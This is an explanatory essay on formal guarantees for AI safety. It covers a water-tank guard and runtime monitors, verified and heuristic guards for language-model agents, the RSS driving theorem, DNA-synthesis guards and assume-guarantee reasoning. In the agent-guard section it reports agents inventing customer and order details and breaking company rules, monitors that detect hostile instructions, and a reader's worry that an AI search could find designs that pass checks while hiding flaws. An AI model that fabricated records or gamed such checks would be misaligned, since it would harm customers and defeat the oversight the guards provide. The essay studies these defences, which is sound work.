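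The paper's examples differ greatly in difficulty. In one, an AI translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier proves that the two versions do the same thing. The world model has to describe little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do, so this example is close to Sha's sorting problem. In another, a "climate agent" designs geoengineering schemes that verifiably stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Nobody has a world model that could support such a proof, and critics doubt that anyone could build one.

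*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the more modest claim that the approach should suit scientifically well-understood tasks that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as managing an electricity grid or a supply chain. The essay says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

The essay also considers an AI so capable that even its choice among acceptable answers might be dangerous. It proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of influence. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, including the tank, where any inflow up to 4 litres is acceptable. For these tasks, the essay suggests a looser limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

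### When the model leaves something out

Now suppose rain falls into the tank at 1 litre a second and the world model doesn't include rain. The AI requests 4 litres and the guard accepts. After one second the tank contains 90 + 4 + 1 = 95 litres. Shutdown then adds 6 litres and the rain adds 1 more, which makes 102, so 2 litres spill.

The proof was valid, but it assumed that the inflow was the tank's only source of water.

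One remedy is a more cautious model. If the engineer allows for up to 1 litre of rain in each of the two seconds, the condition becomes

90 + u + 1 + 6 + 1 ≤ 100,

and the guard accepts at most 2 litres. This caution has a price, because the tank now fills more slowly even in dry weather. If the engineer allows for 2 litres of rain a second, the guard cannot accept any inflow at all until somebody uses some of the water.

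Another remedy is runtime monitoring, which compares the system's actual behavior with the model's predictions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. Like a simplex switch, a ModelPlex monitor checks each command before it takes effect. It also checks whether the sensor readings still fit the model, and switches to a safe fallback if they don't.

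After one second of rain, the monitor would find 95 litres in the tank where the model predicted 94. By then it is too late, because shutting down at 95 litres still leaves 102 in the tank. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a guard can discard a bad command before it has any physical effect, but can detect an error in the model only from effects that have already occurred.

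So a monitor needs a margin. Suppose the engineer keeps 2 litres in reserve, and the guard accepts at most 2. After a second of rain the level is 93 instead of the predicted 92. The monitor orders a shutdown, which ends at exactly 100. The reserve is the same size as the allowance for rain, but it covers any surprise that adds no more than 2 litres in those two seconds, including a leaking pipe or someone adding water with a hose. The engineer still has to decide how large a surprise to prepare for, which no proof can settle.

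The fallback must be safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a self-driving car in traffic. They propose a backup system that maintains a smaller set of core safety rules and assumes less about the car's surroundings.

### How long a guarantee lasts

In dry weather, the tank stays at 100 litres for good once the inflow has stopped. If it is still raining, the tank overflows a second later, and the guard cannot prevent this. The allowance for rain therefore supports a guarantee for only two seconds. A longer guarantee would need a drain or a lid.

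Many guarantees have a time limit for a similar reason. Errors in the model have more chances to matter the longer a system runs, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and each step lasts a second. The formula then guarantees a minimum chance of safety of 99.4% over a minute, about 70% over an hour, and less than 0.02% over a day. The true chances may be much higher, but a guarantee of less than 0.02% is of little use.

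Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the AI for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another period. Critics object that guarantees over short periods would be impractical. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a simplex guard never needs to look far ahead, because it only has to check that the backup could still take over after the next step or two.

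The reply is convincing for a tank with a reliable shutdown, and for other tasks where the backup works and any harm would appear quickly. It is much less convincing for harms that accumulate. A guard that checked two seconds ahead would have accepted every command that sent river water to Flint, where the damage took months to build up.

### Guards for language-model agents

The tank's guard monitored only one number. But an agent built on a language model may change bookings, edit files or send payments, and people usually write its rules in English. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the survey of plan verification, also covers attempts to build guards for such agents.

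It found that runtime monitoring was the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses to detect hostile instructions, review an agent's reasoning for signs that it has departed from its task, and scan the code the agent writes. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, LlamaFirewall reduced the attackers' success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. However, it relies largely on heuristics, so it is not a verified guard.

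Researchers have come closer to the verified design in experiments. VeriGuard, from Google, writes a policy, verifies it in advance, and uses it to check the agent's actions. AgentSpec gives engineers a small language for writing rules, and a monitor applies those rules in milliseconds. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. ProbGuard uses records of past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. In tests on household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed about 80% of their tasks.

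Other tools check the whole plan before the agent starts. AgentProof examined 18 agent workflows and found that 55% violated a policy on human approval. But it needs a fixed workflow, and most agents plan as they go. A monitor can handle changing plans, although the survey notes that a monitor's guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

All these guards need rules that a computer can check, and automatic translation from English into such rules has been unreliable. In one test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically correct 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Results were better for temporal logic, which can express rules such as "verify the customer's identity before changing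 a booking". Between 44.4% and 86.11% of those translations had the right meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

The temporal-logic figures come from a 2023 study, and current models may well do better on both tests. Even at 86% accuracy, about one rule in seven would not mean what its author intended.

### The "verifier tax"

In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the guarded agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and within the rules. The survey treats this finding as the most consequential, though it comes from a single study. The researchers tested agents built on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Some agents acted without a guard, while others had to submit each action to a checker that had the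 company's rules and could send the action back for revision. The researchers counted a task as a safe success if the final records were correct and the agent had broken no rule along the way.

| Model and setting | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed, with guard | Completed safely, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
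| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe success stayed the same or rose slightly with a guard in all four settings, so this result isn't evidence that guards reduce it, as the survey suggests. The agents hardly ever completed a task safely with or without a guard. They also often failed when the checker rejected nothing. Across the guarded designs, agents succeeded in 21.3% of the episodes with no rejections or errors, 18.7% of those with rejections alone, and 7.7% of those with both rejections and technical errors, such as invalid tool calls. The "tax" is clearer in the amount of computation, since guarded agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

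The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop setting. Sah and colleagues' audit found that this model had used invented customer or order details in 93.7% of its shop episodes, yet they record only 157 interventions in its 345 shop episodes run with the guard. The 94% presumably covers a narrower class of violations than the audit does.

More importantly, nobody had verified this guard. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so the study provides little evidence about how well a verified guard would work. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing part of it with a conventional program that checks every identifier against the records the agent has retrieved. That check is simple enough to specify exactly, and an engineer could plausibly verify it.

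The survey rates its certainty in the finding as "Very Low", as it does for seven of its nine main claims. Newer models are also far better at such work. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports an October benchmark in which an agent must establish every required fact before it takes a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and software, which used a recent Claude model, got 67.2% of cases entirely right. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the benchmark did not test a guard. But the small models used in the earlier study probably explain much of its near-zero rates.

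A guard can even improve an agent's performance if it does more than refuse. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers a model away from any action that would break a rule about the order of events and has it generate a permitted action instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 100% refers to rules that the researchers had already written in formal logic, for a shop and an airline.

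## How well do guarantees hold outside the formal model?

The water tank needed only a very short world model. A road needs a longer one, because other drivers, the weather and the state of the brakes all affect whether two cars collide. But the physics of braking is simple, and engineers have a theorem about it. Living things are far harder to model, and critics doubt that anyone can prove much about what a piece of DNA will do to a human body.

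### A theorem about following distance

The theorem comes from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules stated precisely enough to support proofs. They wanted an alternative to counting test miles. They estimated that an hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planning software.

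The simplest rule in RSS is to keep far enough behind the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up and has yet to react. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d is the gap between the two cars, in metres.
- v is the speed of the rear car, and w is the speed of the front car.
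- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the weakest braking the rear car applies once it has reacted.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

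Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Before it reacts, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.3 metres. The gap must therefore be at least

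15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres.

That is about 2.8 seconds of driving. The familiar two-second rule would give 60 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof also has to rule out a collision before then. It assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so once the two cars have the same speed, the rear car is faster from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula covers both.

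The car applies the rule continuously. When the gap falls to d, the car has ρ seconds to react, and then it brakes at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. As with the tank, the argument reduces safety at every future moment to a condition that a computer can check now.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that responsibility-sensitive safety fits the simplex architecture. The formula is the switch and the prescribed braking is the backup controller, so a neural network can drive without restriction while the gap is safe.

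But each rule covers only one kind of situation. Crossings, merging traffic and cars that cut in each need their own rules and proofs, and Hasuo calls the number of situations huge. Where no rule applies, the guard leaves the AI to act on its own.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that "staying in the parking lot" is the only way for a car to avoid such positions.

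Their aim is that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident. They base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns that duty into five rules:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

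If everyone on the road followed the rules and kept to the assumptions behind them, there would be no accidents. Hasuo considers this unrealistic because human drivers will break the rules, but he argues that the rules would still help determine who is liable. By this reasoning, a car that follows them is not responsible for an accident. Manufacturers have an interest in that conclusion because uncertainty about liability is one of the things holding back their business.

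Freedom from blame is a weaker property than safety, since a passenger can be injured when a drunk driver hits a car that was not at fault. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit.

Some such weakening is unavoidable, though. No car on a public road could satisfy a specification that it never be in a collision, so no one could prove that a car satisfies it. RSS replaces that specification with one that a car can meet.

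### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat b and B as numbers for regulators to choose. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, asked what information a real car would need for those numbers to be right. The inquiry was friendly, since Intel employed Weast, funded the research and was testing RSS with Mobileye. The researchers confirmed the formula for ordinary cases but found many complications.

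A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. Ice and water reduce that grip, cornering uses up some of it, and a downhill slope works against the brakes. Suppose the rear car in the example can manage only 3 m/s² instead of 4. Its braking distance rises from 124 metres to 165, and the gap it needs rises from 83 metres to about 125. If it kept to 83 metres and the front car braked hard, it would hit the front car, by then stationary, at about 16 m/s (57 km/h).

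This calculation assumes that the front car still brakes at 8 m/s². If the road limits both cars to 3 m/s², the front car also takes much longer to stop, and the formula requires only about 31 metres. So the worst danger comes from a difference in grip between the two cars. Koopman and colleagues describe how this might happen on a snowy road: the front car brakes on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

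They calculated the gap for a range of conditions, with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a response time of half a second. Some of their results show how much the gap varies; g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s².

| Rear car's braking is at least | Gap if the front car brakes at up to 1 g | Gap if the front car may brake harder than 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g (good grip) | 41 m | 72 m |
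| 0.3 g (poor grip) | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m | 727 m |

A single distance safe in all these conditions would be over 700 metres. People wouldn't tolerate a car that kept that distance on a dry summer's day, and other drivers would keep filling the gap.

The rear car cannot inspect the front car's brakes. Koopman and colleagues say that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but owners fit better tyres and brakes. To be certain of avoiding a collision, the rear car would have to assume that the front car could stop instantly, which raises the gap in the 30 m/s example from 83 metres to 139. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set a reasonable limit on braking instead. The theorem would then depend on a limit chosen as a compromise between safety and traffic flow, and the proof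 would not apply if the front car braked harder than that.

The rear car's own braking ability is not fully known either, because its brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle. Other assumptions can fail suddenly, for example if a boulder lands in front of the car ahead and stops it faster than any brakes could, or if the car ahead slides backwards down an icy hill.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case where the formula itself gives the wrong answer. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 3, with everything else unchanged. The formula now gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in a much shorter distance. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car before it reacts, and another 0.9 metres before it has slowed to the same speed. Two cars less than 1.65 metres apart would therefore collide, even though their calculated stopping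 positions put the rear car behind the front car.

The theorem holds under its assumption that the front car has the stronger brakes, but an engineer could easily make this mistake by using the formula and forgetting that assumption. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover both cases.

### Dividing the road into smaller domains

To handle the range of road conditions, they propose dividing the operating domain into many "micro" domains, each with its own limits on grip, slope and braking. One might cover flat, dry highways at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another might cover hills with patches of ice. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each. The car then has to determine which domain it is in from the temperature, the map, the weather forecast and other observations. It might switch to the ice domain as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, before it detects any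 ice.

They admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere. The proof for each domain is as strong as before, but the car is safe only if it has picked the right domain, which is a matter of probability. The approach still helps in practice, because engineers can test separately how well the car recognises ice and can make it slow and cautious wherever it is unsure.

The problem is still open. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also says that fixed parameters are either unsafe or too conservative in real driving conditions, and that earlier methods had no source of knowledge about the car's surroundings during driving. It proposes adapting the safety margins using a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text. This may well produce better margins, but it makes the theorem's premises depend on an unverified network.

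The required gaps are long partly because b and B are set cautiously, and partly because the basic rule considers braking but ignores steering. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing, calls the RSS distances "intentionally conservative" and notes that a car unable to stop in time may still be able to swerve. Extending the rule to permit swerving would allow shorter gaps, but the proof would also need to cover whatever is in the next lane.

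All of this assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if perception misses that vehicle, nothing guarantees that the car will obey even the first rule. The formula uses the distance and speed of each nearby car, so it cannot account for one that is missing from its inputs.

### A car that is safe "modulo assumptions"

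David Manheim's essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes a layered car design that combines these pieces. The bottom layer is a verified kernel, such as seL4. Above it, the car has sensors with measured failure rates, backups and error detection. Verified code then applies the RSS rules to the sensor data. A neural network drives the car, but the verified code blocks any command that would break a rule.

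The result is a mixture of proofs and measurements, and a simple calculation shows how they combine. Suppose the sensors miss a car ahead once in ten million hours, and the road has less grip than the rules assume once in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that the proofs eliminate software faults completely. The chance per hour that something undermines the guarantee is then at most

1/10,000,000 + 1/100,000 + 0,

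or about 1 in 99,000. Almost all of it comes from the road. A better proof would not improve the figure, and neither would better sensors. Someone would have to find a more reliable way to judge the grip, or keep a longer distance.

Manheim added the words in square brackets after publication, at the suggestion of the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. "Modulo" is mathematicians' shorthand for "apart from". Dietterich distinguished ordinary sensor noise, which engineers can measure, from situations unlike anything the system has met before. For example, people keep inventing new ways of getting around, and toddlers, deer and kangaroos don't follow traffic rules. A self-driving car would have to detect when a situation was new to be cautious at the right moments, and Dietterich thinks no method can guarantee this. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

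Manheim agreed with that in general, but said that his own, narrower goal was a car that does not cause accidents. This distinction helps with accidents caused by other, reckless drivers, but much less with novelty, because a car that hits a new kind of scooter it failed to recognise has caused the accident.

Another reader objected to the original claim that cars following the rules would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. The reader said that the road might be slippery, the software might misread the lane layout, or an obstruction might force the car off the marked road. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for meteors, lightning and pedestrians who jump out where they shouldn't.

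They also disagreed about pedestrians. On a residential street, RSS requires a car to be able to brake without coming within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian. The reader argued that a car could satisfy this rule and still drive dangerously if the rule's assumptions about how pedestrians move were wrong. Manheim replied that nobody expects a human driver to avoid every person who leaps out from behind an obstacle. That is a reasonable standard for deciding blame, but assurance depends on how often people do leap out, which a theorem about cars cannot establish.

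Even "cause" is hard to define. One commenter imagined a car skidding on ice that the city should have salted, or on oil from a lorry that overturned by accident. Lawyers can argue for years about such cases. RSS avoids the difficulty by defining in advance which behaviour counts as reasonable, but its definitions cover movement along paths, so they do not cover the city's failure to salt the road.

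In the most technical objection, a reader predicted that the guard would either restrict the network so much that the car could no longer drive well, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim called this the hardest part of his plan but not an impossible one, because many of the rules come down to limits on speed and distance, which are easy to check. He is right about following another car, but the fifth rule, to avoid a crash whenever possible, is much harder to check. He said that the guarantee against being at fault doesn't generally need that rule. Omitting it makes the proof easier, but it is the rule that makes a careful driver brake for somebody else's mistake.

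### From roads to DNA

DNA synthesis machines build strands of DNA from a sequence of letters the user supplies. Laboratories use them for ordinary research, but someone could also use one to make part of a dangerous virus, which a capable AI might help design. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that, as he reads it, would require each machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

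Hatfield-Dodds supports checking software and maintains a testing library that about a million developers use. But he argues that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches real bodies closely enough before anyone can trust a proof that a sequence is harmless. He would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

Other critics of guaranteed safe AI develop this complaint further, starting from the fact that proofs concern symbols. Their example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the lander's software for design faults. The check did not cover the physical process of landing, or hardware faults such as a short circuit or a defective transistor. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth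 of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

The figures are crude, and the average includes missions from the early years of spaceflight. But the comparison shows why it is useful to ask, for any verified component, how much of the total risk came from the faults the proof rules out.

The critics add that the harms people fear most are too complicated to model. A DNA sequence might encode a virus, or somebody might insert it directly into human cells. They argue that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would require a physical simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

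Even a perfect simulation would need accurate data to start from. In 2024, researchers at Google finished a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes, and it would describe only one person. Proofs can't supply missing measurements, even though AI has made proofs far easier to produce since the critics wrote.

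### Proving something narrower

Defenders of the proposal reply that the aim was always to build machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or that make only sequences from an approved list. They say this is a more modest aim than proving a sequence harmless, which nobody needs to do.

With an approved list, a biosafety board could examine each sequence and, if satisfied, sign it with a secret cryptographic key. The synthesis machine would hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Before starting, the machine would check that the signature is valid for exactly the sequence it received. An engineer can prove that the machine never runs without a valid signature, and the proof involves no biology. It resembles the proof for the DARPA quadcopter, which ignored any message without valid credentials.

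The proof assumes that the board has judged correctly, that nobody has stolen its key, and that users cannot open the machine and bypass the check. To prevent such a bypass, the defenders propose hardware that erases its keys when somebody tampers with it. Somebody must also make sure that no unguarded machines are available, because a proof about one machine does not limit what another can do. These are real difficulties, but they are much more familiar than simulating a human body.

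A list of forbidden sequences is more convenient, because researchers can make anything else without asking, but it gives a weaker guarantee. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter. A machine that refused only exact matches would make any of these variants, some of which might be just as dangerous, and the theorem "this machine never makes a listed sequence" would still be true.

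The narrower property is provable because it leaves the biological judgement to people. That division of labour is sensible where a competent board has time to review each request. It would not help with a sequence that the board approved because nobody yet understood what it did.

### Sound without being exact

The defenders also reply, more ambitiously, that an inexact model of the biology would be enough if it were sound. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, allows a range of outcomes that always includes the real one and usually includes many others.

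Suppose scientists can score how strongly a viral protein attaches to human cells, and a protein that scores 50 or more can let the virus in. The synthesis machine refuses any sequence whose protein might reach 50. A crude model is sound, meaning that the upper limit it gives is never below the true score. For a protein whose true score is 20, it gives a limit of 45, which is 25 too high, but the machine is still right to make the sequence. A more refined model is not sound. It gives 48 for a protein whose true score is 52, an error of only 4, and the machine makes a dangerous sequence.

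The defenders say the critics ask for too much when they demand a simulation of the whole body. Predicting how often a patient will cough might well require one, but to show that a virus cannot infect anybody, they say it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in. For a virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins, that would mean 90,000 comparisons, each involving a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

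Physics offers other examples of bounds that need no simulation. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring conserves energy, so its total energy limits how far it can stretch the spring. If the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is 2 joules, the limit is 20 centimetres, because ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2. This limit holds for ever unless somebody pushes the weight, and finding it doesn't require calculating where the weight will be at any particular moment. Sceptics also doubt that systems such as brains or large neural networks have any equally simple law that would limit what they do.

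In the biological version, it is hard to show that the model is sound. The list of surface proteins would have to be complete, and the calculated maximum for each pair would have to be a true maximum. Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown, and that some RNA in the gut was recently found to assemble itself into rectangles for reasons nobody understands. A protein missing from the list would be like the rain missing from the tank model. The comparison also covers only one route to harm, since a toxin can injure people without entering their cells in this way.

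### When caution forbids everything

An overly conservative model can make the guard refuse everything, as happened when the tank's engineer allowed for heavy rain. Suppose the crude model can show only that unfamiliar proteins score no higher than 70. The machine must then refuse all of them, including the one whose true score is 20, so it is useless for research on new proteins even though the guarantee holds.

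Some critics regard this as the central weakness of guaranteed safe AI. They accept that sound models exist, because a model that allows every possible outcome is sound, but they do not believe that anyone can build a sound model of a complicated domain that still permits useful actions. The following distance of 727 metres is a mild case of the same problem. Engineers can reduce it to a practical distance by measuring the road's grip and dividing the conditions into smaller domains, but nobody yet knows how to make such divisions in biology.

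Manheim suggests allowing many more false alarms than missed dangers, and permitting only what people are reasonably sure is safe, much as cautious people avoid doing things that might be illegal. The defenders of the protein comparison concede that forbidding entry into human cells would block some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. A more accurate model would not solve that problem, because those therapies do have the forbidden property.

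The defenders suggest refining the rule in stages. Scientists would collect antibodies that each neutralise one of the suspicious proteins, and the machine would refuse only sequences for which no antibody existed. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring network would look for the proteins in the environment. The defenders acknowledge that this is beyond present capabilities. The guarantee would also then depend on a public health system as well as on a machine.

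Engineers already build safely with imperfect models, and defenders of formal guarantees often cite bridges as an example. The world has about five million bridges, many have lasted for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Their designers used equations, tables of material properties and generous safety margins rather than simulating every atom, and a computer could check that a design follows all the rules.

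One reader replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could look for a design that met every rule but had a fatal weakness that the rules didn't cover. An AI searching millions of designs for one that passes the check might find such a design even if nobody intended it. So a model that is reliable enough for honest engineers may not be reliable enough for a guard. The guard's model has to be right about the unusual cases that a powerful search is likely to find, and engineers have the least experience with those cases.

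### Harming nothing elsewhere

Suppose a program runs on a perfect computer, its specification matches what its users want, and the proof is correct. One commenter in this debate, who supports formal verification, argued that even then, proving that the program works as intended is very different from proving that it harms nothing else.

His example was a program that communicates with other computers on the internet. Somewhere, a server is running an old version of the MySQL database with a flaw that nobody has discovered. A particular series of requests will trigger the flaw and damage the data. Each request is normal, and any specification of polite behaviour would allow it. The programmer wants to prove that the program will never send that series.

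The two statements have different forms. The usual one is:

For every input x, the program's response to x satisfies the specification.

This refers only to the program and its inputs, so an engineer can prove it from the code, however strange or hostile the inputs may be. The other statement is:

For every system that the program can affect, and everything the program may do to it, that system comes to no harm.

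To prove this, the engineer would need to describe each of those systems, including its undiscovered flaws, and define harm for each one. Proving the program secure against attack does not help, because a program that is secure against attack can still harm the outside world.

The engineer could avoid the problem by proving that the program affects nothing outside itself, but then the program would be useless. The engineer could instead restrict it to a short list of permitted actions on systems that somebody has already described. The guard on the tank does this, and it works because the pump can affect only the water level. A program that can affect more things requires a longer description.

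Omohundro and others who favour verified infrastructure would prove that each server can withstand any request, rather than that each program is harmless to every server. If the owner of the database replaced it with a verified one, the series of requests would do no damage. This is at least possible in principle for software, and AI-written proofs have made it much more affordable, but every old and forgotten server would remain exposed until somebody replaced it.

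The commenter chose software because it is the easy case. A database is digital, so an engineer can copy it exactly and rerun the fault as often as necessary. Proving that a strand of DNA does no indirect harm poses the same problem, but nobody has the source code of the human body or can replace the body with a verified version.

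## Do safe parts make a safe whole?

A proof about one component does not cover what happens when engineers connect it to another. Computer scientists have a rule for combining such proofs, under which safe parts make a safe whole if somebody also proves that the parts fit together. Engineers who study accidents reply that problems usually arise in that extra step, because people rarely write down everything one part assumes about the rest.

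### The assume-guarantee rule

Few components are safe in every setting, so the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a method now called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract, which pairs an assumption about its surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. By the definition in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), a component meets its contract if the guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies the assumption. The whole system is then safe if:

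- every component meets its contract;
- each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and from what the engineer assumes about the outside world;
- the guarantees together imply the property that the whole system needs.

Suppose two 100-litre tanks stand one above the other. A supply pipe fills the upper tank, which releases water into the lower one. Each tank has a controller that reads the level once a second and opens a valve if the level is 80 litres or more. An open valve lets out 5 litres a second from the upper tank and 6 from the lower. Both tanks start below 80 litres.

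| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tank | At most 5 litres a second flow in | It never overflows, and it releases at most 5 litres a second |
| Lower tank | At most 6 litres a second flow in | It never overflows |

The lower tank's contract is easy to prove. While the level is below 80 litres, the valve is shut, and one second's inflow can raise the level to just under 86 at most. From 80 litres upwards, the valve lets out at least as much as flows in, so the level stops rising and never reaches 86. The same argument shows that the upper tank stays below 85.

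After that, the engineer only has to compare the contracts. If the supply pipe never delivers more than 5 litres a second, the upper tank's assumption holds. The upper tank then releases at most 5 litres a second, which is within the 6 the lower tank can take, so neither tank overflows. This comparison doesn't depend on how the controllers work, so it remains valid if the engineer replaces either controller with another that meets the same contract.

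Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, express a component's part of the proof in two lines. Let s be the component's state, i its input, u(s, i) its next state and v(s) its output. Let φ be the condition for a safe state, α the assumption and γ the guarantee. The engineer has to prove that

if φ(s) and α(i), then φ(u(s, i)), and

if φ(s), then γ(v(s)).

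For the lower tank, φ(s) means the level is below 86 litres, and α(i) means at most 6 litres flow in. Capucci and Myers require a separate proof for the wiring between components. For the two tanks, that proof consists of comparing 5 with 6.

Now suppose the upper tank gets a new controller. When the level reaches 80 litres, it releases 8 litres a second until the tank is empty. The upper tank still never overflows, and the proof about the lower tank is still valid. But the lower tank now gains 2 litres a second even with its valve open. If it starts at 80 litres, it is full after ten seconds, when the upper tank still has about 50 litres to release. Each part has a correct proof, but the whole is unsafe. Checking the rule reveals the problem immediately, because 8 is more than 6.

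The comparison can also fail when the whole is safe. If the upper tank released 8 litres in one second and nothing in the next, the lower tank could handle the flow, but the flow would violate its contract. The engineer would need a subtler assumption about the flow. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for a class of communicating programs, that a suitable assumption exists whenever two programs are safe together. The proof uses a complete description of the second program as the assumption about it, so the theorem does not guarantee an assumption simpler than the program. For components with a finite number of states, an algorithm can construct the weakest sufficient assumption, according to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013).

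### Circular assumptions and feedback

Contracts can appear to support one another when the reasoning is circular and establishes nothing. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), which applies contracts to an aircraft's controls, describes two components that each assume a positive input and guarantee a positive output. When each component's output feeds the other's input, each guarantee seems to establish the other's assumption. But both components can output −1 without breaking their contracts, because neither received a positive input.

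Engineers avoid this problem by reasoning one time step at a time. Each component must guarantee a positive output at the next step if its inputs have been positive at every step so far. If both outputs also start out positive, then by induction they stay positive at every later step. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses a similar condition for two controllers that rely on each other. As long as one controller has kept its guarantee so far, the other's assumption must hold for one more step.

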